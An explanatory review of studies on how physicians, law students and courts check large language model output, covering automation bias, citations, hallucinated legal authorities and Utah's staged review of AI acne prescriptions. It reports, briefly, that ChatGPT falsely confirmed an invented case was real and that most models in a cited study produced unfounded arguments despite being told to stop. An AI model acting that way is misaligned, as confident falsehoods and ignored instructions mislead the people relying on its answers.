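A system prompt can change what reviewers see, but it can't make them more careful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 output with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with scans, either without AI or with output in one of the formats. The researchers produced the output in advance with different prompts, and the radiologists saw only the finished text. The table gives the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed when its explanation was also wrong.

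| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 80.0% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians recognize errors. The table gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. Part of the gain came from GPT-4, which got one more case right with the step-by-step prompt than with the plain one. The reasoning had no significant effect when the team compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

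The evidence against the list is stronger. A list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage a physician from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4 was wrong on 5, 7 and 4 of the 20 cases in the three formats, so some of the difference may come from which cases it got wrong.

The results also show that rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. In the step-by-step group, radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of its right ones. GPT-4 alone still scored higher, so by the formula above, the radiologists must have replaced fewer than about 37% of its wrong diagnoses with the right one.

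Other studies also found that explanations did not fully protect users from biased advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice.

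No published trial seems to have compared reviewers who used the same assistant with and without an instruction to state its confidence or cite its sources. Two studies come close. In one, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

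The trial by Qazi and colleagues averaged ratings from three models of different families, which is a more independent check than an assistant's rating of its own answer. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested assistants on Indian contract law and found that Meta AI made high-confidence errors at a rate of 31.7%, while its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. A traffic light based on that stated confidence would have been green for many wrong answers. The Qazi trial therefore supports adding an outside rating more than it supports adding a prompt line such as "state how confident you are".

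The closest evidence on sources comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer and its sources. The assistant was built on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

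| | Physician thought a source supported the assistant | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, assistant right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that seemed supportive were associated with better decisions when the assistant was right and much worse ones when it was wrong. The study didn't randomize how supportive the sources were, and physicians whom the assistant had already persuaded may have read them more generously, although the instructions asked for a separate judgment. The bottom row also has only 48 decisions. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of a prompt that only demands citations, because a real source that seems to fit can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

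### Law students and court files

Trials in law have mostly measured the speed and quality of written work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, is more relevant to errors because it compared Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Each student completed two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Michigan Law (2025), and the AI tools improved the work on four of the six tasks. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using Vincent had about the same rate of hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but added hallucinations. Minnesota Law's *Can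 Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* says Vincent reduced hallucinations, which is probably true relative to o1-preview. Students could correct both tools' output before submitting it, so their review did not remove all of o1-preview's hallucinations.

The stage at which people use AI may matter too. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a newer trial in which students who used AI early in a task did better later, even after losing access to it. It also discusses the risks of using AI to revise finished analysis.

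The clearest gain in accuracy comes from a narrower task for which the evidence is readily available. When a debt collector sues and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, but only if the documents meet a list of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments granted by the Los Angeles court. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, another kind of error should have reduced the amount, and 32% needed amendments before judgment. Human review without AI was therefore far from a perfect standard. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average about 55 pages.

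The team built an assistant that finds relevant quotations in the case file, checks them, and then writes a recommendation from them. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The benefit was largest for requirements that involve a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the citations, because the students without the assistant had no AI recommendations. The task is also unusually well suited to review, because everything the reviewer needs is in the file and a highlighted quotation takes seconds to check, whereas a lawyer checking a cited case has to find and read an entire decision.

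### Invented authorities in court

Errors that a law office misses in review can become public. Demir reports that on October 19, 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. The documented cases include judges' own orders.

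An October 2026 order shows that the output of a specialist tool still needs checking. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note that prominent law firms were also still filing hallucinated material in April 2026, even though they have the staff and databases to catch it.

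In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer tried to check one of the cases ChatGPT had given him by asking it whether the case was real, and it wrongly said it was. Telling a model in advance not to invent anything may not work either. Demir cites a legal study in which most models produced arguments even after being told to stop if there was no factual basis for them.

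At least one party represents itself in about three-quarters of US state civil cases. Lou and Shin argue that people without a lawyer give a model the kind of input most likely to cause errors, with important facts missing or buried, and are also the least able to spot those errors. A model can base its answer on a user's mistaken belief about the law, and the answer then seems to confirm that belief.

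These records count only the failures that an opponent, a clerk or a judge noticed and that someone then reported. They don't give the number of filings prepared with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The rise in 2026 may reflect more use of AI, less careful checking, or more people looking for invented cases. The records also omit the errors that lawyers caught before filing, which are the cases where professional review worked. The Los Angeles audit avoided these problems by examining every judgment in a sample, whether or not anyone had complained. A similar audit of ordinary court filings would show much more about how well lawyers check AI output than a longer list of sanctions would.

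### Duties to check

Professional rules make the person who signs the work responsible for it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), checking AI output is part of a lawyer's duty of competence, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Courts have been stricter about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court said lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, wherever it came from. Appellate courts have punished unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. Demir's examples are *Noland* and *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 decision of the federal Sixth Circuit.

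California and Texas are writing more specific rules, and only one of the three measures below is in force.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts | Policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output | In effect since September 1, 2025 |
| California State Bar's proposed change to its rule on candor | Lawyers | Checking that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Public comment closed August 6, 2026; not adopted by October |
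| Texas Supreme Court's proposed changes to its procedural rules | Anyone who signs a filing | A representation that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval June 26, 2026 |

Under the *Noland* standard, a lawyer who told an assistant to cite only real cases would still have to open each one. The Texas wording seems best suited to wholly invented cases. It may be harder to apply to real cases cited for more than they support, which is the problem in more than 40% of the matters in Charlotin's database.

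A rule can require checking, but people seem to learn the habit partly from bad experiences. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show which caused which, because students who check more will also find more fabrications.

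### Utah's staged review

Reading everything an assistant produces can take as much time as the assistant saves. A pilot in Utah, which began on October 5, 2026, reduces the checking in stages. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

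The early stages take little reviewer time. If a review takes three minutes, the first 500 take 25 hours in total. If the service then grows to 1,000 prescriptions a week, reviewing them all would take 50 hours a week, while reviewing a sample of 50 would take two and a half. These volumes and times are only illustrations, but a company would want to move to sampling to save reviewers' time.

The checks also differ in what they can catch at each stage. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the first 100 have a 63% chance of including at least one error, which the physician can stop before it reaches the patient. The next 400 will include about four errors, but patients may already be using the treatment by the time of the review. In the sampling stage, 1,000 prescriptions a week would include about ten errors, and the weekly sample of 50 would contain one every other week on average. If the error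 rate rose to 5%, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one error in the first week. A weekly sample is therefore a reasonable way to detect a large rise in errors, but it gives an individual patient very little protection.

Rare dangers can get through every stage. An error that occurs once in 2,000 prescriptions has only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. If the physician finds no errors in 500 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, assuming the physician recognizes every error. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only about 65% of the cases where the assistant was wrong. At that rate of detection, the limit rises to about 0.9%. The physician may also be working from the same information as the AI, which would not include an allergy the patient forgot to mention.

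The short list of skin treatments probably improves safety as much as the review does, because it limits the harm from any one mistake. The same schedule would be much harder to justify for drugs with dangerous interactions. Physicians could make their checks more informative by choosing a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. This would reduce automation bias but add a few minutes to each of those cases. The schedule is also based on patient counts, but the 500 early reviews are evidence about the model and instructions in use at the time. If the company later changed the model or its system prompt, returning to full review for the next 100 patients would take about five hours.
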